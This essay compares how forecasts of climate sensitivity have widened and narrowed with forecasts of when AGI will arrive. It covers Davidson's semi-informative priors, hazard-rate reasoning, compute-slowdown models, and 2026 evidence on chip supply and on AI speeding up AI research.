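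More recent simulations suggest how much the future width of the range could vary. In *Learning Climate Sensitivity from Future Observations, Fast and Slow*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Droegemeier (2025) chose a true sensitivity, used a climate model to generate artificial observations of temperature and ocean heat for 2020 to 2050, and worked out what a scientist would infer from them. With a true value of 3°C, the 5th-to-95th percentile range shrank by 42%. Across all the true values they tried, the range ended at 40% to 109% of its original width, and high values were the hardest to learn. With a true value near 5°C, the range was still 2.9°C wide at the end of the century, and the central estimate was still off by about 16%.

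The cause is the deep ocean, which takes around 200 years to adjust, compared with about ten for the upper layer. Thirty years of observations mostly reveal the fast part of the warming, but the slow part makes up more than half of the total when sensitivity is high. The same observations constrained a shorter-term measure much better: the warming reached when carbon dioxide doubles after rising 1% a year. Its range shrank to 33–44% of its original width, whatever the true value.

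These figures are probably optimistic. Bauer and colleagues generated the observations with the same model they used to interpret them, and they assumed that feedbacks stay constant as the planet warms. They expect that allowing feedbacks to vary would slow the learning.

### Learning that moves away from the truth

A wider distribution can be closer to the truth than the one it replaces. Hannart and colleagues therefore separate disconcerting learning, which increases a distribution's spread, from negative learning, which increases its bias. Either can happen without the other. Michael Oppenheimer and two co-authors introduced the term "negative learning" in 2008 for scientific beliefs that move away from the right answer as information comes in.

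Research on the ozone layer in the early 1980s is an example of negative learning. Chemists were measuring reactions between gases in the upper atmosphere more precisely, and by 1984 the expected long-run loss of ozone at 1980 emission levels had dropped to between 2 and 4%. Their models generally left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, which they assumed were too slow to matter. Then scientists discovered the ozone hole over Antarctica, where those reactions turned out to be decisive. The chemists had learned more about the reactions in their models, but their forecasts had become worse.

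Forecasters can see a distribution widen as it happens, but they can usually recognise negative learning only in hindsight. The IPCC's 2013 revision probably involved both, because it widened the range by adding values between 1.5 and 2°C, which the 2020 assessment placed outside even its very likely range. Still, nobody in 2013 knew what was wrong with the historical estimates, so the IPCC could hardly have ignored them, and widening the range was reasonable.

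### Is width a fair measure of progress?

Hannart and colleagues conclude that the uncertainty in climate sensitivity is a poor measure of progress in climate science. The record up to 2013 supports them. Derbyshire and Morgan (2022) point out that assessments kept reproducing the 1979 range while climate models became more sophisticated. A funder who judged the field by that range alone would have seen no net progress in 34 years and a step backwards after 2007. Yet over that period researchers had developed two new ways of estimating sensitivity, and their conflicting results exposed a gap in the understanding of clouds and oceans.

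The narrowing in 2020 is a harder test, because the range narrowed as knowledge improved. Sherwood and Forest attribute the narrowing partly to new evidence and partly to a new method. IPCC authors may not carry out new research, so they had looked for agreement among published estimates. The 2020 team estimated how probable all the evidence together would be under each possible sensitivity. The combined evidence counted against low values. High values were hard to obtain from known feedbacks and implied more warming since the last ice age than had occurred. Some of the narrowing therefore reflects better use of evidence that scientists already had.

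Uncertainty fell because researchers found out why the low historical estimates were misleading and gave them less weight. Hannart and colleagues had instead expected it to fall eventually as further evidence confirmed the initial surprise. After a surprise, a distribution can narrow around either the new view or the old one, and which one can't be predicted from the widening itself.

A range can also be narrow because it leaves out plausible assumptions. Sherwood and Forest reviewed studies since 2020 that claimed still narrower ranges and were not convinced, because each study relied on one plausible set of assumptions and ignored the alternatives. Sherwood has a stake in this because he led the 2020 assessment those studies would replace, but the general complaint is well supported. Earlier studies had sometimes drawn barely overlapping distributions from essentially the same evidence,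 and in the 2020 assessment, switching between two defensible priors moved one end of the range as much as dropping a whole line of evidence.

I think the width of a range is a bad measure of research progress over a few years and a somewhat better one over decades. Even over decades, it is worth checking why the range narrowed.

### How far the parallel with AI dates goes

A simple AI forecast has almost the same skew, because it also divides by an uncertain number, the orders of magnitude of effective compute gained per year. If six more orders of magnitude are needed and the rate is 1.5 a year, the wait is four years. Raising the rate to 2 shortens the wait by one year, while lowering it by the same amount, to 1, lengthens the wait by two.

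AI forecasters also rely on indirect evidence that is more informative about the near future than the distant one. Benchmark results are probably good evidence about next year's coding tools, but much weaker evidence about the last obstacles to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually everything. If those obstacles account for most of the remaining time, several years of good data could barely reduce the uncertainty about late arrival dates, much as thirty years of temperature data would leave it uncertain whether climate sensitivity is high.

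Climate scientists can study past warming and cooling, and evidence from the last ice age helped lower the top of the range in 2020. AI forecasters have no earlier arrival of human-level AI to study, so they may find it harder to shrink the long tail of late dates in their forecasts.

Climate sensitivity is also close to a physical constant. It does not depend on government decisions, and it barely changes while scientists measure it. The arrival date of an AI milestone depends on investment, regulation and the choices of a few companies, some of which may respond to the forecasts. Evidence about that date can go out of date, so forecasters cannot simply combine old measurements with new ones.

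The largest difference from climate sensitivity is that an AI arrival date is the date of an event, so the forecast is resolved on the day the milestone arrives. Each day that passes without an arrival rules out one more possible date, even if no other evidence comes in. No single observation will reveal the climate sensitivity, and the slowest part of the warming will take centuries to appear.

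## Forecasts based only on AI not having arrived yet

Suppose a forecaster went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and heard once a year that human-level AI had not yet arrived. How should this news change the width of their forecast? *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), which Tom Davidson wrote at the funder Open Philanthropy, models nearly the same situation. Its forecaster also hears how many researchers are working on AI and how much computation they use, but learns nothing about what AI systems can do.

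### Trials, failures and the 8% estimate

The milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Davidson defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. In the simplest version of the model, each calendar year is a trial with a fixed but unknown chance of producing AGI. Every year without AGI is a failed trial, which makes a low annual chance more plausible.

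Laplace's rule of succession is the classic way to estimate the chance of an event that hasn't happened yet. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, so after 64 failures the chance of success in the next trial is 1/66. The rule gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036 if each year from 1957 to 2020 counts as a failure. But it would also have given AGI a 50% chance in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the ten-year figure rises to 99%, although nothing about AI has changed. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) proposes a modification to correct how the rule handles time.

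Davidson instead lets the forecaster choose the imaginary record, which consists of what he calls virtual successes and virtual failures. With one virtual success and b virtual failures, the probability of success on the first trial is 1/(b + 1). After n real failures, the probability of success in the next year is 1/(b + 1 + n).

His central first-trial probability is 1/300, which means 299 virtual failures and about a 25% chance of AGI in the first century of research. He based it on how often scientific fields reach their ambitious goals, how often technology transforms work, and how long mathematical conjectures stay open. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. By the end of 2020, the yearly chance had fallen only from 1/300 to 1/364, which gives about a 4% chance of AGI by 2036.

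Davidson's final estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range from 1% to 18%. He also counted trials by research effort and by computation, which raised the estimate because both were growing fast. He gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible. Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022), a guide to the model, gives a 10% chance of AGI before about 2044 and a median arrival date after 2100.

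### Each empty year adds almost nine years

The effect on width is easiest to work out with calendar-year trials and one virtual success. After n empty years, the chance that the next year is also empty is (n + b)/(n + b + 1). For the year after that it is (n + b + 1)/(n + b + 2), and so on. When these fractions are multiplied together, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator:

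chance of m more empty years = (n + b)/(n + b + m)

This chance falls to 90% when m is (n + b)/9, to 50% when m is n + b, and to 10% when m is 9(n + b). The median remaining wait is therefore n + b years, and the 80% interval is about 8.9(n + b) years wide. Each additional year without AI raises n by one and widens the interval by about 8.9 years.

With Davidson's 299 virtual failures, the interval for the remaining wait ran from 33 to 2,691 years at the start. After 64 years without AI arriving, it ran from 40 to 3,267 years, 569 years wider. In calendar dates, each year without AI arriving moves the early end of the interval later by about 1.1 years, the median by two and the late end by ten.

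The forecaster has still learned something, because the 64 years without AI have ruled out the earliest dates. When both forecasts are counted from 1956, the ratio of the late end to the early end falls from 81 to 32, so the forecast has narrowed in proportion even though it spans more years.

The variance can't be used to decide whether this counts as more or less uncertainty. The chance of a very long wait only halves when the wait doubles, so the mean and variance are both infinite, and the rule that variance falls on average does not apply. The expected width of the 80% interval can still be calculated. At the end of 2020, there was a 363 in 364 chance that AGI would not arrive in the next year, which would widen the interval by 8.9 years, and a 1 in 364 chance that it would arrive, which would reduce the width from 3,227 years to zero. These two possibilities balance exactly, so the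 expected width stays the same even though the interval widens in every year without AGI.

The 8.9-year figure depends heavily on assuming one virtual success. With more virtual successes, the forecaster starts more confident about the yearly chance and learns less from each failure. The table keeps the first-trial probability at 1/300 and changes only the number of virtual successes. The probabilities are Davidson's, and the widths come from a smooth approximation to his model.

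| Virtual successes | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Width of 80% interval at end of 2020 | Added by each empty year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6% | about 21,000 years | 99 years |
| 1 | 4.2% | about 3,200 years | 8.9 years |
| 10 | 5.1% | about 760 years | 0.25 years |
| No limit (fixed yearly chance) | 5.2% | about 660 years | none |

Davidson prefers between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Within that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 barely changes, but the width of the forecast changes more than sixfold. He argues that any other reasonable family of distributions would change the 2036 figure by less than a factor of two, which may well be right. The width mostly reflects assumptions about the next several thousand years, so someone planning for 2036 should probably ignore it.

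### What the hazard rate does to the remaining wait

Davidson's result, in which the yearly chance of arrival falls with each failure, is one case of a general rule about hazard rates. As time passes without an arrival, each percentile of the forecast moves later at this speed:

hazard rate now / hazard rate at that percentile's date

Each month that passes without AI arriving removes that month's hazard from the start of the forecast. To keep a 10% chance of arrival after the interval ends, the late end must move until the interval has regained the same amount of hazard. If the hazard rate there is a tenth of today's, the late end must move ten months. The same happens in Davidson's model, where the late end moves ten years for each year without arrival.

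The 80% interval therefore widens whenever the hazard rate is lower at its late end than at its early end. If the rate falls throughout, the remaining wait gets longer and its interval gets wider. If it stays constant, neither changes, and if it rises throughout, both shrink.

The exponential distribution has a constant hazard rate, meaning that the chance of AI arriving in a given year, if it hasn't already, is always the same. If that chance is 5%, the 80% interval for the remaining wait runs from about two years to 45, no matter how many years have already passed without AI. This suits a forecaster who is certain of the yearly chance and so has no reason to revise it after each failure. Davidson rejects the distribution for AGI because the yearly chance would stay the same even after 10,000 years of failed research.

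After enough failures, Davidson's model behaves almost exactly like a Pareto distribution, in which the hazard rate is inversely proportional to the time already waited. People call this pattern Lindy's law when they apply it to technologies that are expected to last longer the older they are. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that lifetimes must follow a power law if the expected remaining life is always proportional to age. In Davidson's model with one virtual success, the mean wait is infinite, so the proportionality holds only for percentiles such as the median.

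Davidson warns against applying the rule "it has lasted this long, so expect as long again" too early. The rule works only once the wait has far exceeded what people expected at the start. A building that has stood for a month, for example, will probably stand for much longer than another month, because we already know how long buildings usually last.

The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, is closer to most published AI forecasts. Its hazard rate rises to a peak and then falls. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) found that the lognormal fitted the lifetimes of stored facts better than an alternative whose hazard rate can only rise or only fall. Most of the lifetimes it observed were in the phase where the lognormal's hazard rate is falling.

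A lognormal forecast can therefore narrow for a while and then widen. In the earlier example, with a median wait of ten years and an 80% interval from 4.6 to 21.6 years, the hazard rate peaks after about 15 years. The interval is 16.9 years wide at first, 16.0 after ten years without AI and 17.7 after twenty. A vaguer forecast, with the same median and an interval from 2.8 to 36 years, widens from the beginning, even though its hazard rate rises for the first six years. Its interval grows from 33 years wide to 36 after five years without AI and 40 after ten.

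A rising hazard rate today therefore doesn't guarantee that the forecast will narrow. In the earlier long-tailed forecast, the hazard rate rises after one year without AI arriving. But the probability of arrival in year 40 also rises, from 8% to 10.4%, and the 80% interval widens from three years to 38.

Davidson also tried models in which AGI requires several achievements, one after another. In these models, success is almost impossible in the first few years. The yearly chance of success rises as it becomes more plausible that researchers have completed most of the steps, then declines slowly. After about 50 years, these models agreed with the simple one to within a factor of two, because the forecaster never learns how many steps remain.

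### Only the forecasts that were wrong so far get updated

People stop forecasting a milestone once it has arrived, so a series of published forecasts covers only years in which it had not yet arrived. The forecasts can widen throughout such a series even if every forecaster is consistent.

In a version of the model with a finite variance, the hazard rate starts at 10% a year and, with three virtual successes, falls to 7.5% after ten years without AI. The standard deviation of the remaining wait starts at 26 years. There is a 42% chance that AI has still not arrived after ten years, and the standard deviation then rises to 35 years. In the other 58% of cases, the date is known and the variance is zero. Averaged over all cases, the variance falls from 675 to 506, as the law of total variance requires, but it rises in the only case where the date still has to be forecast.

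The same selection affects the centre of the forecast. A commenter on *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* gives the example of rolling a 20-sided die until it shows a one. Just before the winning roll, the player still expects to need 20 more rolls. The player could have predicted this error from the start, but no consistent forecast would have avoided it. Similarly, a long record of forecasts putting AI "decades away" does not by itself show that the forecasters reasoned badly.

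The fact that AI has not arrived yet can raise a forecast's variance by only a limited amount, though. The variance after a period without AI can be at most the earlier variance divided by the probability the forecaster had given to AI not arriving in that period. If a forecaster gave AI a 10% chance of arriving this year, its not arriving can raise the variance by at most 11% and the standard deviation by about 5%. If a published forecast's standard deviation rises by more than that, the forecaster must have used other evidence or changed the model. The limit does not apply to the 80% interval, which can widen sharply, as it did in the long-tailed example.

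### How much can an empty year tell us?

The main objection to this kind of forecast is that non-arrival is weak evidence compared with direct measurements of what AI can do. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 1% each year on one view and 0.1% on another. A year without AGI then has a 99% chance on the first view and a 99.9% chance on the second, so it hardly favours either. In the earlier two-world example, a single slow-looking year favoured the slow world by 3.5 to one. It would take 138 years without AGI to favour the 0.1% view that strongly.

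Years without AI count more heavily against forecasts of imminent arrival. If one forecast gives AI a 20% chance of arriving each year and another gives it 2%, about six years without AI favour the lower forecast by 3.5 to one. Davidson similarly concludes from his model that the failure to develop AGI by 2020 was a good reason to doubt very high chances of early success, but a poor reason to put the chance of AGI by 2036 below about 5%. To go lower, a forecaster would have needed to think AGI extremely difficult before research began.

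When the Epoch AI guide appeared on the forum LessWrong as *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, one reader argued that a "first trial" at AGI has no clear meaning and that the method is useless. Davidson can avoid the first complaint by choosing a chance of success over the first 50 or 100 years and working backwards. The second is harder to dismiss, because if most of the forecast comes from a weakly supported starting assumption, the calculation does little more than keep the forecaster consistent.

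Davidson agrees that the model leaves out what many people would consider the best evidence, namely the abilities of current systems, estimates of how far researchers have come, and the opinions of experts. He meant it as a starting point for forecasters to adjust. For example, someone who looked at the AI systems of 2021 and ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 could count those years as failures in advance, which lowered his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The same adjustment would be a poor summary of the evidence today, because it includes the fact that AGI did not arrive by 2025 but leaves out how much AI improved over those years.

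An earlier paper by Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen had a more modest aim. According to *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, they used a Pareto distribution to forecast when people would have a clear idea of how much progress remained before AGI. They compared this to predicting when a plane will start taxiing to the runway. Once people have that clear idea, forecasts should be based on measured progress instead of on AGI not having arrived yet.

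### Counting computation instead of years

Davidson included some information about progress by redefining a trial as a 1% increase in the computation used to develop the largest AI system so far. With these trials, his central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 was 15%, compared with 4% when each trial was a calendar year. A year in which this computation grows tenfold contains about 231 trials instead of one, so it offers many more chances of success but also counts as many more failures if it ends without AGI.

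One version starts counting at 10²¹ arithmetic operations, a rough estimate of the computation needed to run a human brain for two weeks. It gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 10⁴¹ operations, an estimate of the computation performed by animal nervous systems during evolution. These choices correspond to 20 virtual orders of magnitude of failure. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, used about 2.5 orders of magnitude more computation than the starting point. Davidson's cautious assumption was that training runs would grow by another 3.3 orders of magnitude by 2036. The earlier formula then gives 3.3/(20 + 2.5 + 3.3), or 13%. His aggressive assumption of 6.3 orders of magnitude gives 22%.

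The same formula gives an 80% interval of 2.5 to about 200 further orders of magnitude for the computation needed. The upper figure is implausible if 20 were enough for evolution. Davidson therefore recommends a different distribution when the forecaster has a likely upper limit. In his example, he spreads 80% of the probability evenly across the orders of magnitude up to 10⁴¹ and puts the remaining 20% beyond that.

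That change raises the 2036 estimates only moderately, to 15% and 28%, but it reverses the effect of failure. Each order of magnitude starts with a 4% chance of producing AGI. After the first 2.7 fail, the chance for each remaining one rises to about 4.5%, so the remaining wait gets shorter. Whether non-arrival should lengthen or shorten a forecast depends largely on whether the forecaster has good reason to believe in an upper limit.

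Either version gives a chance per order of magnitude, which forecasters must then convert into a chance per year. If computation grows more slowly, each year contains fewer trials, so the yearly chance falls even if the chance per trial stays the same.

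## What slower growth in computing power does to late dates

To turn the chance of success per order of magnitude into a date, a forecaster also has to estimate how fast effective compute will grow. If it grows by one order of magnitude a year, a milestone that needs three more orders is three years away, and an error of one order shifts the date by one year. If growth slows in 2030, the same error still shifts dates before 2030 by one year but may shift later dates by four or ten years. A forecaster can then learn more about how much compute a milestone needs and end up with a wider range of dates.

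### From a requirement to a date

The milestone arrives when effective compute has grown by the required number of orders of magnitude above today's level. Because effective compute only rises, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the requirement give the 10th and 90th percentiles of the arrival date. The 80% interval in years is therefore the time effective compute takes to grow from the low end of the requirement to the high end. If those ends are 2.6 orders of magnitude apart, the interval is 2.6 years when compute grows by one order a year, about 10 years at a quarter of an order a year, and about 26 years at a tenth.

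The yearly hazard rate falls in proportion to growth, so a fourfold drop in growth cuts it to a quarter.

A slowdown affects a forecast most when it begins while computing power is within the range of estimates for what AI requires. The early dates then stay the same while the late ones move later, so a symmetric distribution for the requirement becomes a distribution of dates with a long right tail. The tail in estimates of climate sensitivity comes from dividing by an uncertain number, but this one can appear even if the forecaster knows the growth path exactly, because growth slows partway through the range.

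### "This decade or bust"

Dwarkesh Patel gave a well-known statement of the idea in a June 2025 post for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He wrote that AGI forecasts are "very lognormal" and that "It's either this decade or bust", but he immediately softened "bust" to a lower probability per year.

He argued that AI progress had come mainly from training compute, which had grown more than fourfold a year for the leading systems. That growth could not continue past 2030, because training would need too many chips, too much electricity and too large a share of the world economy. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have made the easier discoveries, at least within deep learning. So the yearly chance of AGI would fall steeply.

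Patel gave even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. The second date falls after the slowdown he expected, which helps explain why he called his distributions "super wide" and thought the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

Patel has since changed his mind about the dates. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best human experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change. He also cites evidence that AI already accelerates AI research, including Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports that Claude models led more than 26% of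 the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

The new view is broadly consistent with the old claim about compute, since both put the best chance of AGI in this decade. Patel now thinks the requirement for AGI is closer to being met. News of that kind narrows a forecast by moving probability from the later years, when compute grows more slowly, to earlier ones. But if AI takes over much of the research, the claim that algorithms must improve slowly after 2030 becomes much harder to defend.

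### A model that ties progress to compute

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn the idea into equations for forecasting METR's time horizon. The first makes the horizon Y depend on effective compute:

Y = F(A × C)

C is training compute, A is the efficiency of the algorithms, and F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how algorithms improve:

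dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that a company spends on experiments, and λ and β are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β. More experiments raise it, and past discoveries lower it because the remaining ideas are harder to find. The growth rate can stay steady only if E^λ and A^β rise at the same pace, which means that

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

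If experimental compute stops growing, algorithmic progress gradually slows toward zero. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that if inputs keep growing at their recent pace, the rate of algorithmic progress closes half the gap to its steady level within months.

Finally, they assume that training and experiments each take a fixed share of a company's research compute. The growth rate of the horizon then equals

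s × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

where s is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute. The horizon and OpenAI's research compute had both grown at roughly constant rates up to 2025, so in this model s must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the horizon.

Two steady trends alone don't show that one drives the other. Staff numbers and revenue also rose over the same years. The causal claim comes from the second equation, which leaves out researchers.

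### The Llama and Qwen test

The model makes one testable prediction. If s is constant, then among AI models built with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, with the same slope in every family of models.

Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of openly available language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They measured the Llama models on METR's own tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though the trend flattened at the top of that range. Meta had trained Llama 3.1 models of all sizes on the same text, which was far more than is efficient for the smallest. Correcting for such inefficiencies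 raised the share of variation explained to 95%. The estimated slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon nearly three times as long.

They do not consider this decisive, because it covers only two families, some levelling-off remained after the correction, and other models of AI progress also predict a constant slope. Combining the slope with METR's data gives an estimate of about 3.5 times a year for algorithmic progress, but the 95% interval is roughly 2 to 37 times, so even the present growth of effective compute is poorly known.

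### Delays grow with difficulty

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's own 2025 projection of its compute spending to 2030. Under that projection, compute grows at close to its historical rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. They forecast that AI would then reach one-month tasks at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the trend is simply extrapolated. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

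The delay is longer at 80% reliability because AI reaches a given horizon later at that level, so more of the remaining growth has to happen in the slow years. A delay that grows with difficulty widens a forecast because it pushes late dates back more than early ones, whereas an equal delay for every milestone would only shift it. Someone unsure whether a milestone needs one-week or one-month tasks therefore has to allow for a wider range of years after a slowdown that delays harder tasks more.

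If the levelling-off in the Llama and Qwen data is real, slower growth in computing power causes longer delays. In a version of the model that includes the levelling-off, the delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rises from two years to seven.

More recent horizons fit the model less well. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reports in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, updated in October 2026, that the horizon doubled every seven months before 2024 and every four months since. If horizon growth were strictly proportional to compute growth, compute would have had to grow about 1.75 times as fast as before, measured in orders of magnitude per year. 80,000 Hours instead attributes the faster doubling to a new training method, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model doesn't account for changes like that, which is a reason to treat its exact dates as illustrations.

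### When better knowledge gives a wider interval

Suppose that in January 2026 a forecaster's estimate of how much more effective compute a milestone needs is normally distributed, with a mean of 2.7 orders of magnitude and a standard deviation of one. Effective compute grows by one order a year until January 2030, then by 0.25 orders a year in a mild slowdown or 0.1 in a severe one. The starting rate is realistic, since 80,000 Hours estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year and that better algorithms make it go three times further, which comes to about 1.1 orders a year.

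The 80% interval for the requirement runs from 1.4 to 4.0 orders of magnitude. This corresponds to arrival dates from mid-2027 to the last days of 2029, a span of 2.6 years. The slowdown doesn't affect this interval yet, because the late end falls just before the slowdown begins.

Suppose evidence about the requirement arrives all at once, so that no time passes in which AI could fail to arrive. The evidence is equivalent to a measurement of the requirement with an error of about 1.3 orders of magnitude, and it cuts the standard deviation from 1 to 0.8 whatever the result. The variance falls by 0.36, so before the result is known, the posterior mean must have a standard deviation of 0.6 around 2.7.

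| Result | Mean requirement (orders) | 80% interval, mild slowdown | 80% interval, severe slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evidence | 2.7 | 2.6 years | 2.6 years |
| Good news, one standard deviation | 2.1 | 2.05 years | 2.05 years |
| As expected | 2.7 | 2.05 years | 2.05 years |
| Bad news, one standard deviation | 3.3 | 3.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Bad news, two standard deviations | 3.9 | 4.8 years | 10.4 years |
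| Average over all results | 2.7 | 2.4 years | 3.2 years |

The interval narrows by a fifth in orders of magnitude in every row after the first, so all the widening comes from the conversion to dates. Good news can't shrink the interval below 2.05 years, because computing power grows by one order of magnitude a year until 2030, however close the milestone is. Bad news pushes the late end past 2030, when each tenth of an order of magnitude takes nearly five months in the mild slowdown and a year in the severe one.

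In the severe slowdown, the forecaster should expect the evidence to widen the interval. The expected effect switches from narrowing to widening when growth in computing power falls below about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Even in the severe case, 71% of the possible results narrow the interval, but the other 29% can widen it so much that the average width rises.

The expected variance falls in both cases, from 1.9 to 1.3 squared years in the mild one and from 5.6 to 4.2 in the severe one. The 80% interval can still widen because, before the evidence, it left out a 10% chance of very late dates. Bad news also matters less to someone planning for 2030 than the wider interval suggests. Bad news of one standard deviation lowers the chance of arrival by then from 90% to 81%, while the interval in the severe case almost doubles.

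The example also supports Patel's point about the yearly chance. If the milestone has not arrived by January 2030, its chance of arriving during that year is 89% with continued growth of one order of magnitude a year, 37% in the mild slowdown and 17% in the severe one.

### Money, power and chips in 2026

Through 2026 the leading companies' spending showed little sign of slowing. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's compute spending has grown about threefold a year.

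Growth in the world's supply of AI chips has already slowed somewhat. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) puts the growth of total capacity at 3.3 times a year since 2022, while *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts its latest yearly growth at 2.6 times. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

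A company's computing power can grow faster than the total supply only if the company takes a larger share of it. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, said that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the computing power coming online in 2026. If supply keeps growing 2.5 times a year and their purchases grow fourfold a year, they will be taking all of it in a little over two years. If their purchases grow threefold a year, that will take six years.

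Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's building programme as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand is strong too, with the use of AI output apparently growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Still, capital spending on AI is close to $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks that markedly accelerating compute production would require dramatic economic changes.

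The supply of data centres also looks secure for the next year or so. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts under construction and expect about 50 gigawatts of new capacity in 2027. They add that the shortage could move to chips.

Chips are the more serious limit around 2030. AI already takes about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, so AI's share can double only once more. After that, supply depends on new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. 80,000 Hours thinks ASML at full capacity might support only 20% more chip production a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, the compute available for AI would then grow by about 50% a year. Electricity could also become a limit, since another tenfold expansion by 2030 would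 take 40% or more of the US supply, though AI companies could afford two or three times today's price for it.

A recent cut to forecasts of spending on AI chips points the same way. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook* (456X Semi-AI, 2026) reports that on 13 November 2026, 11 days after its previous version, SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast for 2027 by 19% to $627 billion and its forecast for 2029 by 41% to $796 billion. The new figures imply that spending will grow about 13% a year between 2027 and 2029, down from 32% in the earlier version. Falling prices account for most of the cut, so purchases of computing power would grow considerably faster than spending. A revision of this size in under two weeks also suggests that nobody knows the growth path after 2027 very well.

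### How severe would the slowdown be?

Compute growth of 50% a year is 0.18 orders of magnitude, slightly below the crossover of 0.2. But effective compute also includes better algorithms, which this figure leaves out. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers to their second equation. They estimate that algorithmic progress at OpenAI depends about two-thirds on staff and one-third on experimental compute, and that staff numbers have grown about 60% a year. With these estimates, halving compute growth would cut horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%, so they conclude that adding staff changes little.

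It matters more in a deep slowdown, when compute contributes less. Their formula then gives these growth rates for effective compute:

| Growth in compute | Growth in research staff | Orders of effective compute gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 60% a year | 0.36 |
| 50% a year | none | 0.23 |
| none | 60% a year | 0.13 |

The severe slowdown of 0.1 orders would require both hiring and growth in compute to slow further. If staff numbers stayed flat, growth in compute would have to fall to about 19% a year. The chip limits that 80,000 Hours describes allow growth of about 50% a year, which leads to something like the mild slowdown, in which evidence still narrows the interval on average.

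Hiring can probably continue quickly for a few more years. OpenAI had about 300 employees in 2021 and about 3,000 by March 2025. 80,000 Hours expects growth in the research workforce to last until the end of the decade and slow in the early 2030s. It estimates that if growth in both compute and staff slows dramatically, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. That is a slowdown by a factor of 2.5 to 3.5, compared with four in the mild version of the example and ten in the severe one.

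A war over Taiwan, a deep recession or strict regulation could still cause the severe version. But none of these follows from the ordinary limits on chips and power, so a forecaster who relies on one should give it its own probability.

### If AI does the research

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues acknowledged that their model rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve algorithms faster and faster without needing more hardware. A year later, there is much better evidence about how much AI speeds up its own development.

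The main source is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports the team's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

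The doubling is uncertain. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are treated, and it drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. The team saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that conclusion.

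A further objection, made by Tadepalli (2026) in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, is that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more compute for testing their ideas. In his model, software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where compute means the part used for research. Doubling the pace of progress then takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays fixed, but only twice as much if compute doubles too. Allowing for the extra compute brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

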